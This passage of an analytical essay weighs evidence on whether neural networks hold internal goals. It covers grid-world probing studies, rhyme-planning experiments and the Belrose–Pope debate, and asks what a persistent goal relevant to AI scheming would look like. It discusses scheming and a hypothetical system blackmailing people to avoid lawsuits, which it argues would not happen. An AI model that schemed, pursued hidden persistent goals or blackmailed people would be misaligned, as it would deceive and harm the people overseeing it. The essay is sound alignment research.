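The most relevant experiments put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, the agent took the route with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

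This resembles a devaluation test, since the key has lost its value. The agent mostly passed, ignoring the key in 83% of attempts without a door. Its remaining attraction to the key looks more like a habit, which the researchers suggest comes from the common association between keys and progress in games. But they hadn't first trained the agent to collect keys in this setting, so they couldn't compare its behaviour before and after the key lost its value.

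The researchers then looked for a map of the grid in the model's hidden states. A small nonlinear probe identified the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy. In one case where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. On average, the decoded goal position was less than two squares from the true one.

The researchers wanted to know whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it represented. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would fit a slightly inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid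 better than the decoded one, at about 87% compared with 82.5%.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but many paths run straight for several squares, so guessing the same direction repeatedly would do better.

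The causal evidence is the weakest part of the case. The researchers replaced hidden states with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Changing a single layer at the tokens where they had decoded the map had no effect. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced every layer, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid. The study therefore doesn't show that the agent uses the map, let alone that it compares routes on it.

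### Whether networks have internal goals

How much this matters for attributing goals to a model depends on what a goal is. In *Clean vs messy goal directedness*, Joe Carlsmith, who has studied whether AIs might scheme, describes a clean picture in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine" that includes its model of the world. If someone changed the goal in the slot, the engine would pursue the new one just as well. Carlsmith adds that neural networks may not be divided this cleanly.

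In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is just a way to group patterns of behaviour. They contrast it with goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental in explaining an AI's behaviour. According to them, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal.

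They offer two main arguments about how networks work. One is that a network with a separate goal slot would have to keep information irrelevant to its current goal so that it could serve any other, whereas a network that specialises in its task can take shortcuts.

The other is that an internal objective might tell us little about behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system might pick a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. But it wouldn't blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits, even though its internal objective is to avoid them, because the classifier only recognises features of past cases.

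A realist about goals can accept that they reduce to something simpler and still deny that they reduce to behaviour. They might reduce to a mechanism inside the network that scores possible results. Training the network as a whole doesn't rule out a separate mechanism of this kind, since evolution shaped organisms as wholes and they still have separate organs.

Goals can also be used to predict behaviour that departs from past habits. A chess program that has never promoted a pawn to a knight may do so when that is the only way to win. Someone who thinks the program is trying to win would expect this, even though its usual moves give no reason to. Even the hospital example partly supports the realist, because the odd plan makes sense only to someone who knows that the system scores plans and what the classifier rewards.

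Belrose and Pope were mainly attacking an argument that training will probably produce schemers because there are more ways to be a schemer than not to be one. They reject the argument's assumption that training is equally likely to find any network that does well. Belrose later explained that their discussion of goals was "an argument in the alternative", for readers who still accept some version of that assumption. Evidence about lookahead is relevant only to this secondary argument.

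The path-star cheat fits their claim that training favours specialised shortcuts. However, the networks failed to learn the search because it was hard to find, not because it used too many resources to keep. The forgotten puzzles support their other claim, since Leela represented a winning line that did not determine its move. Zhou and Ackerman add that a model can rank outcomes coherently without the ranking detectably affecting how well the model works.

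The rhyme experiments also give the realist some support. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "green", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a sensible line that led to the new word. This is much like changing the contents of a goal slot and seeing the engine adapt. So a network can keep a target separate from the machinery that works toward it, at least in a narrow task where the same machinery must handle thousands of possible endings.

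### Why a rhyme is not a lasting goal

A target for the next line lacks most of what people mean by a goal when they worry about scheming. "Rabbit" became a target because the previous line ended in "grab it", and it stopped mattering once the model had written the word. The model keeps a tendency to produce such targets when writing poems that need them, but that tendency could itself be a habit.

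Schulz and Scheuber test whether a state is lasting or temporary by starting a new conversation, which removes anything that depended on the earlier text and leaves only what is stored in the weights. The representation of "rabbit" would not reappear unless the new conversation contained a similar couplet. A scheming model would need a goal that persisted across conversations, or one that it could reliably rebuild from very different prompts.

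To find a goal like that, researchers would have to identify an outcome that the model represents and that guides different actions in unrelated conversations, then make that outcome worthless and see whether all of those actions changed. The rhyme experiments follow a target through only one line of verse, and the grid-world study follows one through only a single walk to a goal specified in the prompt.
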